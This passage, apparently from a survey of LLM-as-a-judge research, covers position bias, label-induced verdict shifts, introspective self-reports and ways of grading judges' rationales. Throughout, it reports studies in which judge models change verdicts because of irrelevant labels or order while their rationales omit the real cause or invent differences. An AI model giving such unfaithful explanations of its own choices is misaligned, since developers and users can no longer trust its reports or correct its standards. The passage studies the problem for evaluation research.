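A rate of 18% is realistic. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had models compare every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. When six models of varying ability had written the answers, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When a single model had written all six, which made them much closer in quality, the rates were 25% and 44%. In a smaller sample of these closer pairs, twenty graduate students were inconsistent on 33%, but different students judged the two orders, so that figure includes ordinary disagreement between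 people.

### Labels that change verdicts

Researchers can also attach an irrelevant label to each response and see whether the verdict follows the label. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash in *The Silent Judge*. The models compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a dataset of explanations for non-experts, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After the two texts, the prompt included labels such as "Response 1 was written by a human author", or dates of 2025 for one text and 1950 for the other. The researchers then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

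The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first text when the labels swapped.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, explanations | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New or old | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Human or unknown author | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |

Labels about the author had larger effects on the stories, and labels about the date had larger effects on the explanations. The paper's summary says that the biases are especially strong in creative writing, but this is true only of the author labels.

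GPT-4o picked the first explanation 72% of the time when its label was new and the other's was old, and 42% of the time when the labels were reversed. So the verdict must have depended on the label in at least 30 of the 100 pairs. A faithful judge would have mentioned the date in its rationales for those pairs, but no rationale in any condition mentioned a label.

GPT-4o also picked the first story between 61% and 78% of the time, whatever the labels. This could be position bias, or the first stories could have been better. The researchers swapped only the labels, so the results can't show which.

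*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested six judges on the same two datasets and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The average shift was about 23 points for stories and 18 for explanations. About 2% of rationales for stories and 10% for explanations mentioned the label. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points towards stories with the newer date, but its rationales never mentioned the date.

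The title is too strong, however. When comparing explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's education in 76% of its rationales, the date in 57% and the author's ethnicity in 46%, although swapping the ethnicity label changed its choices by only three points. This looks like the opposite fault, naming a factor that made little difference, but there are two other possible explanations. The count included any explicit reference to a label, so it may include rationales that mentioned ethnicity only to dismiss it. The small overall shift could also be the net result of larger changes in opposite directions.

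The design of these tests may have made the rationales look worse. The judges had to give the verdict before the reason, so the reason could not have led to the verdict. The prompt also called for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which concerns the response's merits. A publication date is hardly a merit in a short story, so a judge that followed the prompt exactly would leave it out. Asking the judges which parts of the prompt had affected their choice might get more faithful answers.

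Judges do sometimes mention influences that sound like good reasons. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that a judge openly favoured answers containing citations, even fake ones, but did not mention the effect of being told that an answer had been refined. This might also explain why Qwen3-235B mentioned education far more often when judging explanations (76%) than stories (13%), although the label affected its choices more for stories. An educated author is more likely to get the facts right, but it is less clear why education would improve a story. If so, judges may leave out the real cause most often on subjective pairs, where it is hardest to present as a merit.

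### Writing the evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) uses labels to test a possible remedy. Five small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) judged pairs of summaries under five conditions.

| Condition | Labels on the two summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | The real source of each summary |
| Flip | The two sources the wrong way round |
| Placebo | A credible badge that carries no information |
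| Reveal after | The wrong sources first, then the real ones once the judge has given a verdict |

In most of the experiments, a single model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the best verdict was a tie. One was labelled as coming from a language model and the other from an older summarising method.

With a plain prompt, the judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts after the real labels appeared. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first made little difference, and they still changed 76% to 82%. In the remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and quotes the passages that support them. It then scores each summary using only those notes, which it can no longer edit, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict. Judges that followed these steps changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts.

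Part of this improvement probably comes from ties, which judges called in 82% to 94% of the blind comparisons with the remedy and almost never with the plain prompt. Ties are right for paraphrases, but the necklace responses really are different, and the experiment doesn't show how well the remedy works on pairs like that.

The researchers also padded one summary with fluent but redundant text. This shifted probability towards the padded summary by 4 to 11 points with the plain prompt, 9 to 14 with the four criteria, and at most 2 with the remedy. Explicit criteria may make this bias worse because extra length can pass as completeness. Rationales written with the criteria also repeated the cue's theme more often.

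Under true labels, all the movement in the plain-prompt verdicts was towards the summary the label favoured, but under flipped labels almost none was. This is puzzling, because judges that simply relied on the labels should have followed the false ones too. The measure is a share of all movement, so a few verdicts could produce a perfect score, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

The paper calls stability under irrelevant labels necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge can be stable without being faithful, or faithful without being stable. For example, a judge that ignores every label but picks the longer summary and praises its accuracy is stable but unfaithful. If a judge instead picks the answer labelled as an expert's and says that it trusted the expert, its rationale is faithful even though its verdict is unstable, and Marioriyad and colleagues accept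 such a judge as faithful. The remedy can therefore make verdicts steadier without ensuring that the rationale identifies their cause. The judge also sees the labels while writing its notes, so a label could affect which passages it quotes.

### Whether models can report their own weights

These tests record what judges happen to mention, but a judge might be able to describe its standards accurately when asked directly. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by giving models standards the researchers already knew.

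They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each choice involved five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. As in the additive model, a character picked the option with the higher total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make new choices, estimated the weights that best explained those choices, and separately asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute.

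After training on choices, GPT-4o's reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights it used, and GPT-4o-mini's had a correlation of 0.50 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). The models could not have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random. Before the training, their reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. They also could not have worked out the weights from their earlier choices, because each question came in a separate conversation.

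The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70, for characters for whom the models had learned no weights and relied on their own assumptions. The trained models come close to the highest correlation that researchers have found in people, which is about 0.80.

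At a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones, rising to about 55% at 0.74.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models from the Qwen3 family. Models of every size learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to regain accurate reports by the end of training. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave reports that were noticeably worse than chance. Of the two sizes of Gemma 4 tested, only the larger gave strong self-reports.

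The most useful result for judges comes from two stages in the training of one 32-billion-parameter model. At the earlier stage, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At the later stage, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model made good choices before it could explain them accurately, so a judge that matches preference labels well may still describe its standards badly.

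Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether the accurate reports came from the same source as the choices, since a report can be true by coincidence or because the model learned it separately. They estimated how much each trained part of a model contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, the average similarity between the patterns was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Training only the early layers of a smaller model also made its reports much better. The researchers suspect that preferences have to be stored early enough in the network for the parts that produce language to use them.

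Researchers disagree about what such reports show. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models' awareness of tendencies they learned in training comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical, arguing that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states, which accurate reports alone can't establish. They tested four open models by either altering their internal activity directly or using the prompt to push them towards a concept. The models often misclassified prompting as direct alteration, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than monitoring their own activity.

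Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett's controls against guessing from the prompt are strong, but they note that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model rather than from observing a decision as it happens. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose in a certain way might also have trained it to describe itself accurately, without introspection.

Stored knowledge may be enough for someone who only wants to know a judge's standards, but a rationale explains a particular verdict. A judge might accurately report that it generally puts a lot of weight on warmth, but that wouldn't explain its verdicts on the 18 pairs where position decided the outcome.

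The task in the experiments was also easier than judging chatbot responses. The attributes of each flat came as a short list of numbers, so the model did not have to work out the relevant differences, as a judge comparing two poems must. A closer test would train a judge on choices between responses, made using known weights on length, warmth and detail, and then ask it to explain individual verdicts.

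### Verdicts with many small causes

The counterfactual definition works well when one factor decides a verdict, but badly when many do. Suppose reply A has ten small advantages worth 0.1 points each, and reply B has one advantage worth 0.65. The judge prefers A by 0.35. Making the replies equal on any one of A's advantages still leaves A ahead by 0.25, so a rationale that names any single advantage fails the first condition. But a rationale that names nothing passes the second, because no single unnamed factor would change the verdict, so an empty rationale would look more faithful than a true one.

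We could test factors together instead. Removing three of A's advantages leaves it ahead by 0.05, and removing a fourth makes it lose. If the advantages a rationale omits must not be enough to change the verdict, it can omit at most three, so it has to name at least seven. There are 120 ways to choose seven of the ten, all equally faithful. HelpSteer3 limited annotators' justifications to 50 words, which is hardly enough for seven reasons.

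Jacovi and Goldberg expected problems like this, because an explanation is simpler than the process it explains and so always loses something. They doubted that anyone would ever find a strictly faithful explanation, and recommended measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. For a judge, this could mean measuring how much removing the named factors changes the probability of the verdict. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.35 gives A about a 59% chance of being preferred. Removing one advantage lowers this to 56%, and removing four lowers it to 49%. A rationale that names four advantages would then score higher than one that names only one, though neither would be perfect.

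A judge could also write that many small things favoured A and none was decisive. This is short and faithful, and it warns the reader not to give any single reason too much weight.

### Verdicts that vary between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair. Suppose a judge picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. On one run, it picks B and writes that B is more detailed. It is unclear what it would have picked on that run if B had been less detailed, because the verdict could have changed by chance.

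A judge might have a 40% chance of picking B, pick it, and cite its extra detail. If the chance would have been 30% without that detail, then the detail did push the judge towards B. The rationale is right about this, but it leaves out that the judge was more likely to pick A. Carla's confident explanation similarly left out that she liked the two responses equally.

Random variation can also look like position bias. If a judge has no position bias and picks its favourite reply 90% of the time, judging each pair in both orders will give conflicting verdicts on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, the same rate as in the earlier example. The pattern of conflicts can show the difference, because a judge that favours the first position picks the first reply both times, while one that varies at random does so in only about half of the conflicts and picks the second reply both times in the rest. Repeating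 each order several times would make the difference clearer.

The inconsistency rates that Feng and colleagues report reflect both causes. The rates barely changed when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. This suggests that chance is not the main cause.

The studies with labels set the temperature to zero, so that a judge always gave its most likely output. This makes the results repeatable, but the number of changed verdicts then doesn't show how strongly the labels affected the judge. A label that lowers the chance of the judge choosing A from 51% to 49% changes the verdict, while one that lowers it from 95% to 55% does not.

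A judge may also apply different standards to different pairs, which Feng and colleagues call situational preference. It might praise brevity when it compares A with B, and thoroughness when it compares B with C. Both rationales could be faithful, because each only has to reflect what moved the judge in that comparison. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, its inconsistencies fell by 16%. They see this as evidence of extreme situational preference, but most of the inconsistency remained, so changing standards are probably only part of the explanation.

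### Invented reasons that decide the verdict

A judge that writes its rationale before choosing can be swayed by mistakes in it. Suppose it writes that only reply A tells the user they are not alone, although B says so too, and then picks A. A researcher could test this rationale in two ways and get opposite results.

One test is to edit the rationale. If the researcher deletes the false sentence, lets the judge continue and finds that it now picks B, then the sentence decided the verdict. The other test is to edit the responses. If the researcher deletes the reassurance from A, and the judge invents some other difference and still picks A, then the reassurance made no difference, even though the rationale gives it as the reason.

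The two tests examine different causes. The written claim influenced the verdict, but the difference described in the claim could not have, because that difference did not exist. A faithful description would be that the judge chose A after wrongly writing that only A reassured the user. The rationale is ungrounded, and it is faithful only in the weak sense that it records a step the judge took.

Something must also have caused the false claim. If the researcher swaps the replies and the judge now writes that only B reassures the user, then position produced the claim and the claim produced the verdict. Ye and colleagues deliberately created a similar chain by giving their judge hints. In both cases the rationale includes the claim but omits what caused it. Editing the rationale alone would make it look faithful, so a researcher would also have to swap the order or remove the hint to detect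 the omission.

Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly warn that a claim that a model is interpretable by construction needs testing like any other. *Faithful or Fabricated?* formally defines an explanation as faithful only if, given the texts, knowing the explanation doesn't change the probability of the verdict. By this definition, a judge whose written reasons affect its choice would fail, while one whose reasons make no difference could pass. The paper uses judges' stability under irrelevant labels instead of testing them against this definition directly.

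Its remedy offers some protection against invented differences, because the judge must quote a supporting passage in every note. The judge could still quote selectively or make up a quotation, but a made-up quotation is easy to catch by searching the text.

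## Comparisons with a checkable answer, and the checkable parts of the rest

Searching a text for a quotation gives the same result regardless of the searcher's taste. For some pairs, a check like this settles the whole comparison. On the restrictive view, only the rationales for those pairs can be correct or incorrect.

### The restrictive view

In the prism example, a rationale can be graded on whether it points out the decisive error, which is the miscalculated height. A rationale that only praises the layout misses it. Graders do not have to ask annotators why they chose an answer, merge a panel's reasons or investigate what influenced the judge. If two graders disagree, they can redo the calculation.

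The error also gives everyone a reason to mark the response down. Ana and Ben care about length to different degrees, but both would want the right height. On the necklace pair, Ana's complaint about length is a reason only for people who share her taste. A grader who marks Ben's rationale wrong for ignoring it can't show him anything he has overlooked. A judge trained on such grades would learn the grader's taste as if it were correctness.

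This is a strong argument, but it relies on people agreeing about what the question is for. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *JudgeBench*, where they hold that a judge should first ask whether a response follows the instructions, then whether its facts and logic are right, and only then whether people would like its style. If the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2" because it at least tries to answer. Few people would object to this order for exam questions, but it is also a standard, and annotators may not always apply it. Some of the pairs that annotators disagreed on in Zhang and colleagues' study contained errors, which the annotators may have noticed but cared less about than something else.

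### How researchers build checkable pairs

The simplest method starts with questions that already have an answer key. Tan and colleagues put hard questions on academic knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming to GPT-4o several times each. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right response with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both responses, style gives a judge little help. The automatic checkers rejected some correct solutions over their formatting, so the researchers had a second model check every response and dropped those on which it disagreed with the automatic checkers. This left 350 pairs.

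An answer key shows which response is wrong but not where its reasoning failed, so it helps to know the error in advance when grading a rationale. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore planted the errors. They took questions with known answers from medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and had GPT-4o turn each short answer into an explanation. GPT-4o then wrote a flawed version by inventing a fact, reversing a logical relationship, making a qualified claim absolute or leaving out an essential condition. This produced 2,092 pairs.

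| How the label arises | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Which final answer is right | Where the wrong response went astray |
| Unit test (code that runs a program and checks its output) | Which program fails, and on what input | Which line is at fault |
| Planted error | Which statement is wrong or missing | Whether there are other errors |

When a judge picked the right answer, Li and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decide whether the judge's rationale pointed out the planted error. A rationale that named some other error got no credit, even though GPT-4o could have introduced one by accident. Claude accepted 622 of 700 rationales from seven judges. A person regraded 120 rationales, most of which Claude had rejected, and agreed with Claude on 110. The person could see Claude's marks, which probably raised the agreement. In the other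 ten cases, the person accepted a rationale that Claude had rejected, and six of these concerned a missing condition.

Omissions are hard to grade partly because a grader needs some basis for treating the missing condition as essential. Leaving a dangerous drug interaction out of medical advice is clearly a fault. The short necklace response also leaves things out, but Ana and Ben disagree about whether a buyer needs them.

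Grading only the rationales that accompany right verdicts can also make a weak judge look better than it is. On 245 pairs that at least one judge got wrong, GPT-4o-mini named the planted error in 75% of the sampled cases where its verdict was right. But its verdicts were so often wrong that it gave both a right verdict and a good rationale on only about 20% of the pairs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 86% and 77%. These percentages are rough because they come from very few rationales.

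### Benchmarks that separate correctness from style

JudgeBench and similar benchmarks test whether a judge picks the right response, regardless of the reasons it gives. A judge sees each JudgeBench pair in both orders and has to pick the right response without contradicting itself. GPT-4o managed this on 51% of pairs with a plain prompt. A judge that tossed a coin each time would manage only 25%, though Tan and colleagues call GPT-4o's result no better than guessing. The best model they tested, o3-mini, reached 81%. With a more detailed prompt, GPT-4o judged 57% of pairs correctly, about the same as its 55% at solving the questions. A model that can't solve a problem may therefore be a poor choice for grading rationales about it.

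*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether reward models detect errors when the wrong response looks better. In one example, a correct response explains that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a second version is false because it replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct version 4.48 and the false one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a third version with the same error and an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

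For ordinary chat questions, the researchers used GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good responses, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they used answer keys and unit tests. They then put every response into three styles: a short summary, a long plain text, and a long text with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The styles match in three of them, the right response has the fuller style in three, and the wrong response has it in the other three. Skywork-Reward, then among the best reward models, picked the right response only 46.6% of the time when the wrong one had the fuller style, compared with an average of 70.1% over all nine comparisons. Averages have since risen, and Wang, Liu and colleagues reported 87.1% for their own judge in 2026.

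However, some RM-Bench labels depend on more than facts. The short responses to chat questions average about 40 tokens (words or parts of words), and the long ones between 350 and 490. A reader might learn more from a long response with one false sentence than from a short one with none. Liu and colleagues count the short one as better, which follows if correctness always comes first. About a third of the pairs concern safety. In these, the response labelled better either refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Most people would agree with these labels, but the labels reflect a policy about when a chatbot should refuse.

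### What "correct" meant in mathematics, code and writing

Ye and colleagues studied their judge's rationales systematically only in mathematics, but they also give one example each from coding and creative writing, each graded by GPT-4o. These examples show how much the meaning of "correct" can vary between areas.

Even when a comparison has a checkable answer, whoever grades the rationale must be able to check it. In mathematics, six graduate students graded rationales for 100 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The trained judge's rationales averaged 3.47 and the untrained model's averaged 2.95. GPT-4o graded the same rationales, but its grades had an alpha of only 0.44 with the students' majority grades. The alpha was 0.62 where GPT-4o could tell which answer was better and 0.13 where it could not. Ye and colleagues therefore left out the questions on which GPT-4o's verdict conflicted with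 the label.

A correct rationale in mathematics had to cover the most important points as well as avoid false statements. One question was how many two-digit numbers can be made from the digits 2, 4, 6 and 7 if digits may repeat. The answer is 16, and the judge rightly chose the response that reached it. GPT-4o gave the judge's rationale 4 out of 5, and Ye and colleagues explain that the rationale left out the other response's mistake. Even here, graders had to judge which points mattered most, and the students sometimes disagreed over whether a rationale deserved a 4 or a 5 because they had different views about whether it covered those points.

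Another example asks for the date 30 days before 12 August 2021. The judge chose the response that gave 13 July over the one that gave 12 July. This was the right choice, because July has 31 days, but Ye and colleagues list the verdict as incorrect, and GPT-4o gave the rationale only 2 out of 5. The low grade may still be partly fair, because the rationale praises detailed reasoning that the response hardly contains. Anyone with a calendar can correct the label, which is the main advantage of a checkable comparison.

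The task in the coding example is to write a program that reverses a list of planets and puts the names in lower case. One response prints the reversed list and then a separate lower-case list, while the other makes both changes at once. The judge picked the first because it was more modular, while also writing that the other accurately met the requirements. Running the programs is enough to decide between the responses, but it can't show how much modularity matters in a program that works.

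The writing example asks for the title of a paper on "comprehensive rural revitalization". The judge preferred "Comprehensive Rural Revitalization: Deep Integration of Strategies and Practices" to "Research on Strategic Pathways for Rural Revitalization from a Multi-Collaborative Perspective", on the grounds that it had broader applicability and sounded more natural. GPT-4o gave this rationale 5 out of 5, though it could probably check little beyond whether the praise sounded reasonable. The rationale also didn't mention that the rejected title lacks the word "comprehensive", which anyone can check. GPT-4o took a point off the mathematics rationale for a similar omission. This is only one example, but it suggests that a 5 for creative writing may mean little more than that the rationale sounds plausible.

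### Checkable faults in a matter of taste

A creative task can still include requirements that someone can check. Wang, Liu and colleagues give an example in which a user wants "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", and adds "count limit 100". Response A offers four slogans with hashtags. Response B offers three under the heading "Tips Ads (Under 100 Characters)". The expert annotator preferred B and made four points:

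- A never mentions the product's name, "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which are inappropriate for ads.
- A goes over 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, two older models, both chose B. o3-mini's reasons were that B states the limit in its heading, uses emoji and labels its options clearly. It mentioned neither the missing name nor the length of A's slogans. o3 mentioned both and noticed that B leaves out playing in advance. Wang and colleagues scored o3-mini's rationale at 0 out of 4 and o3's at 3 out of 4. The scores measure how many of the annotator's points each model found, so o3-mini scored 0 even though its remark that B states the limit is true.

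Checking a response against a length limit can depend heavily on interpretation. With their hashtags, A's slogans have 119, 105, 90 and 120 characters, so three exceed a limit of 100 characters. Without hashtags, they have 95, 77, 70 and 95, so none does. The user also didn't say that the limit was in characters, and if it is 100 words, all four slogans together are well within it. Anyone can count the characters, but A breaks the limit only if the user meant characters and wanted hashtags included. The annotator's reading is reasonable, because online ads often have character limits. Similarly, anyone can see that A lacks the word "Tips", but the user might have wanted ads for tips on relieving stress.

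Even if we accept the annotator's reading, the checks don't settle whether A or B is better. A leaves out the name and breaks the limit, while B leaves out playing in advance, which was arguably the whole message. A rationale that gets these facts wrong is mistaken, but the ranking still depends partly on which faults matter more to the user.

### Penalising only false statements

One way to use the checkable parts is to penalise a judge for false statements about the responses and ignore what it says about standards. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, tried a similar check on a task that allows several valid rationales. Models had to decide whether an image made a message persuasive and explain why. One image shows a well-equipped kitchen, with the message "Make coffee at home". Four people rated its persuasiveness 4, 9, 5 and 3 out of 10, and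 the researchers labelled it unpersuasive. One model called it persuasive because the coffee machine suggests that making coffee is easy. The researchers see this as a shortcut, treating any relevant object as persuasive. But the image does show a coffee machine, and the person who rated it 9 might well have agreed with the model.

Three people judged whether the rationales were grounded in the images and agreed substantially (Fleiss' kappa of 0.68). When GPT-5 did the same check, its kappa with their majority view was only 0.15. Better guidelines, worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, raised this to 0.42. In a further test, people accepted 96% of the rationales that the improved checker accepted, and most disagreements were over rationales that only the checker rejected. Using this checker to penalise false statements would therefore also penalise some true ones.

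Training can improve grounding even when the verdict is a matter of opinion. Under this check, 62% of the rationales from untrained models were grounded, compared with 68% after training with rewards for the answer alone and 79% after training on rationales written by larger models. Lee and colleagues note that only 80% to 86% of the larger models' rationales were grounded.

Suppose a developer applies this approach to the necklace pair and takes off one point for each false statement.

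| Rationale | Score |
|---|---|
| "The short response is better, because 53 words are enough for a simple question." | 0 |
| "The long response is better, because its list gives a buyer more to weigh." | 0 |
| "The short response is better, because it commits to an answer without hedging." | −1 |
| "The short response is better." | 0 |
| "The long response is better, because its word count is an even number." | 0 |

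The check catches the false claim about hedging. It applies equally to the rationales Ana and Ben might write, which seems fair. But it can't show which verdict is better, whether 53 words are enough, or whether length affected the judge's choice.

It also gives a judge no reason to explain anything, because an empty rationale never loses a point. The developer could add a point for every true statement about a difference between the responses, but then the remark about the even number would earn as much as Ben's reason. To exclude that remark, the developer needs a view about which differences matter to readers. Even a very permissive view, which allows any feature that some reasonable reader would care about, is a standard that the developer can't get from counting words.

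### Turning standards into yes/no questions

Another approach is to state the standard and ask whether each response meets it. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) converts people's written feedback into questions of this kind. It starts with feedback on 40,821 pairs of responses, in which annotators comment on each response separately. A language model turns each comment into principles with answers. For example, a comment that some code needed more explanation becomes "includes inline comments: no". The model must quote the passage of feedback that supports each answer.

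The researchers then dropped the 13.8% of principles that a response fulfilled only "partially", because annotators may not mean the same thing by "partly" or "slightly". They also kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had raised a closely similar one, which reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. In a small check, three volunteers compared 126 of the extracted principles with the original feedback, and a majority agreed with 88.9% of the principles. The volunteers agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.45).

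A reward model trained on this data takes a principle as part of its input, so a user can choose the criterion it applies. This makes some rationales much easier to judge. Ana and Ben can both accept that the short response is better on concision, even though they prefer different responses.

On the necklace pair, though, the questions don't settle the disagreement. Suppose the principles are concision and thoroughness. The short response gets a yes for concision and a no for thoroughness, and the long response gets the reverse. Each has one yes, so a developer who wants a verdict has to decide which question counts for more, as in the additive model. Yes/no answers also hide the size of a difference. Responses of 356 and 150 words might both get a no for concision, but Ana would find the longer one much worse.

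Some of the questions are also no easier to check than the original judgement. Clarity is among the most common principles in the data, and two readers can disagree about "is it clear?" as easily as about "is it good?". Wang, Zeng and colleagues reduce this problem in their test set, PrincipleBench, by keeping only questions that all three annotators answered the same way. This makes the answers more reliable, but it probably removes many of the qualities on which tastes differ.

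### Rules that give no credit for style

A stricter approach is to reject stylistic reasons. Li and colleagues wrote a second grading rule for benchmarks without planted errors. Under this rule, a rationale passes if it identifies a substantive strength or weakness, such as a factual error or missing information. It fails if it offers only generic praise or "surface or non-substantive properties (conciseness, formatting, confidence tone)". They left the resulting grades out of their main results and did not check them against human graders.

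This rule makes sense for JudgeBench, where one response is right and the other is wrong, so a judge that praises the formatting is giving an irrelevant reason. But Li and colleagues also intended the rule for MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, and some people may have preferred a response because it was shorter or better laid out.

Two responses can have the same content, one as plain text and the other with headings. RM-Bench includes such versions of its responses, though it doesn't compare them. If annotators prefer the one with headings, every true reason for their preference concerns formatting, and the rule fails all of them. A rationale could pass only by inventing a difference in substance that the grader doesn't catch. If a developer used these grades as training rewards, training would encourage the judge to make things up on exactly the pairs where nobody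 can point to a factual error.

The rule also favours the long response in the necklace pair. "It covers more factors" describes a substantive strength that the short response lacks, so it should pass. "It answers a simple question in 53 words" is about concision, so it should fail. Suppose a judge gets one point when its verdict matches the label and its rationale passes, and half of the labels on pairs like this favour the long response. A judge that always picks the long response for its coverage averages 0.5 points. A judge that predicts every label correctly and gives its honest reasons also averages 0.5, because it gets nothing when the short response is preferred. Training would therefore not reward a judge for learning when people want a short answer.

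A judge might get around this by calling the extra factors irrelevant, which sounds more like a point about substance. Whether the rationale passes would then depend on how the grader reads that word, and the judge would learn to phrase its preferences in the approved way. The rule could even reject a checkable reason, such as o3's complaint in the advertising example that Response A broke the length limit the user had set.

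The rule fails a rationale about style just as it fails one that misses a factual error. A grader could instead leave pairs that differ only in style ungraded, as Sun and colleagues do when they find no verifiable issue that matters. The judge would then get no guidance on how to explain those verdicts, but it would have no incentive to invent an error.

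## Training judges to match reference rationales

A developer can grade the rationale for any pair, even when the two responses differ only in style, by comparing it with a reference rationale. Several research groups began training judges this way in 2026. They obtain a reference for each pair and make the judge's reward depend on how closely its reasons agree with that reference. The method treats the reference as correct, so it matters who wrote it and what they knew at the time.

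Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* why a right verdict is weak evidence of good reasons. A judge with only two options can be right half the time by guessing, whereas somebody who gets a maths problem right has usually reasoned soundly, because there are so many possible wrong answers. On HelpSteer3, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its right verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a small version of RM-R1, a judge trained only on outcomes, for 44%. The researchers counted reasons as flawed when they differed too much from what HelpSteer3's annotators had written, so these rates already depend on a reference.

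### Splitting annotators' reasons into points

Wang, Liu and colleagues also start from the reasons HelpSteer3's annotators gave for their choices. They told GPT-5 to combine the comments on each pair into a single list of short points, keeping only specific problems that the comments support, removing subjective or vague remarks, and ignoring comments that conflict. Their test set includes only pairs with three to seven points, with 250 pairs each from code, general chat, multilingual prompts and science.

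These rules limit what can count as a right reason. Suppose one annotator writes that the extra factors in the long necklace response would help a buyer, and another writes that they are padding. The comments conflict, so GPT-5 should drop both, which keeps the reference consistent but leaves out what the annotators disagreed about. GPT-5 also keeps only problems, so an annotator who loved the sound of "sizzle-hiss" in the bean poem would add nothing to the list.

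One published example shows what remains. A user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. According to Response 1, the user may be thinking of Geoffrey Howe, who perhaps spoke of being "mesmerized" by her, which would have been a metaphor. According to Response 2, no source supports the idea that Thatcher hypnotised Howe. The annotators preferred Response 2, and their comments became three faults in Response 1:

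- It has no evidence for the remark about being mesmerised.
- It does not directly refute the claim about hypnosis.
- Its discussion of metaphor is unnecessary and irrelevant.

Anyone can check the first point by looking for a source. The second is doubtful, because Response 1 does explain that Howe's remark was not a claim that he had been hypnotised. The third depends on the reader, since someone who wonders how the rumour started may find the explanation of the metaphor most useful. DeepSeek-R1 chose Response 1 and praised it for clearing up the name and explaining the metaphor. Response 1 does both, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 3 because it made none of the annotators' points, and not all of those points were good.

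### Matching the points and rewarding the judge

The judge lists its own reasons, and another language model scores how fully each one makes the same point as a human reason, from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a single sweeping remark can't earn credit for several. If s(i,j) is the score for pairing human reason i with the judge's reason j, the total comes from the best possible one-to-one pairing π:

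S = max over π of Σ s(i,j), summed over the pairs (i,j) in π

Rationale consistency = S / (number of human reasons), averaged over the test set

During testing, each judge gives a fixed number of reasons, such as five. For training, the researchers use a formula that also rewards the judge for putting matching reasons first:

R_rationale = Σ P@k × I(k) / (number of human reasons), summed over the judge's reasons k

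R_final = R_rationale × R_outcome

I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise. P@k is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match a human one. R_outcome is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the annotators made four points and the judge gives five reasons, of which the first, second and fourth match the annotators' points. The judge's rationale reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 4, or about 0.69. If the same three reasons came third, fourth and fifth, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4, or about 0.36.

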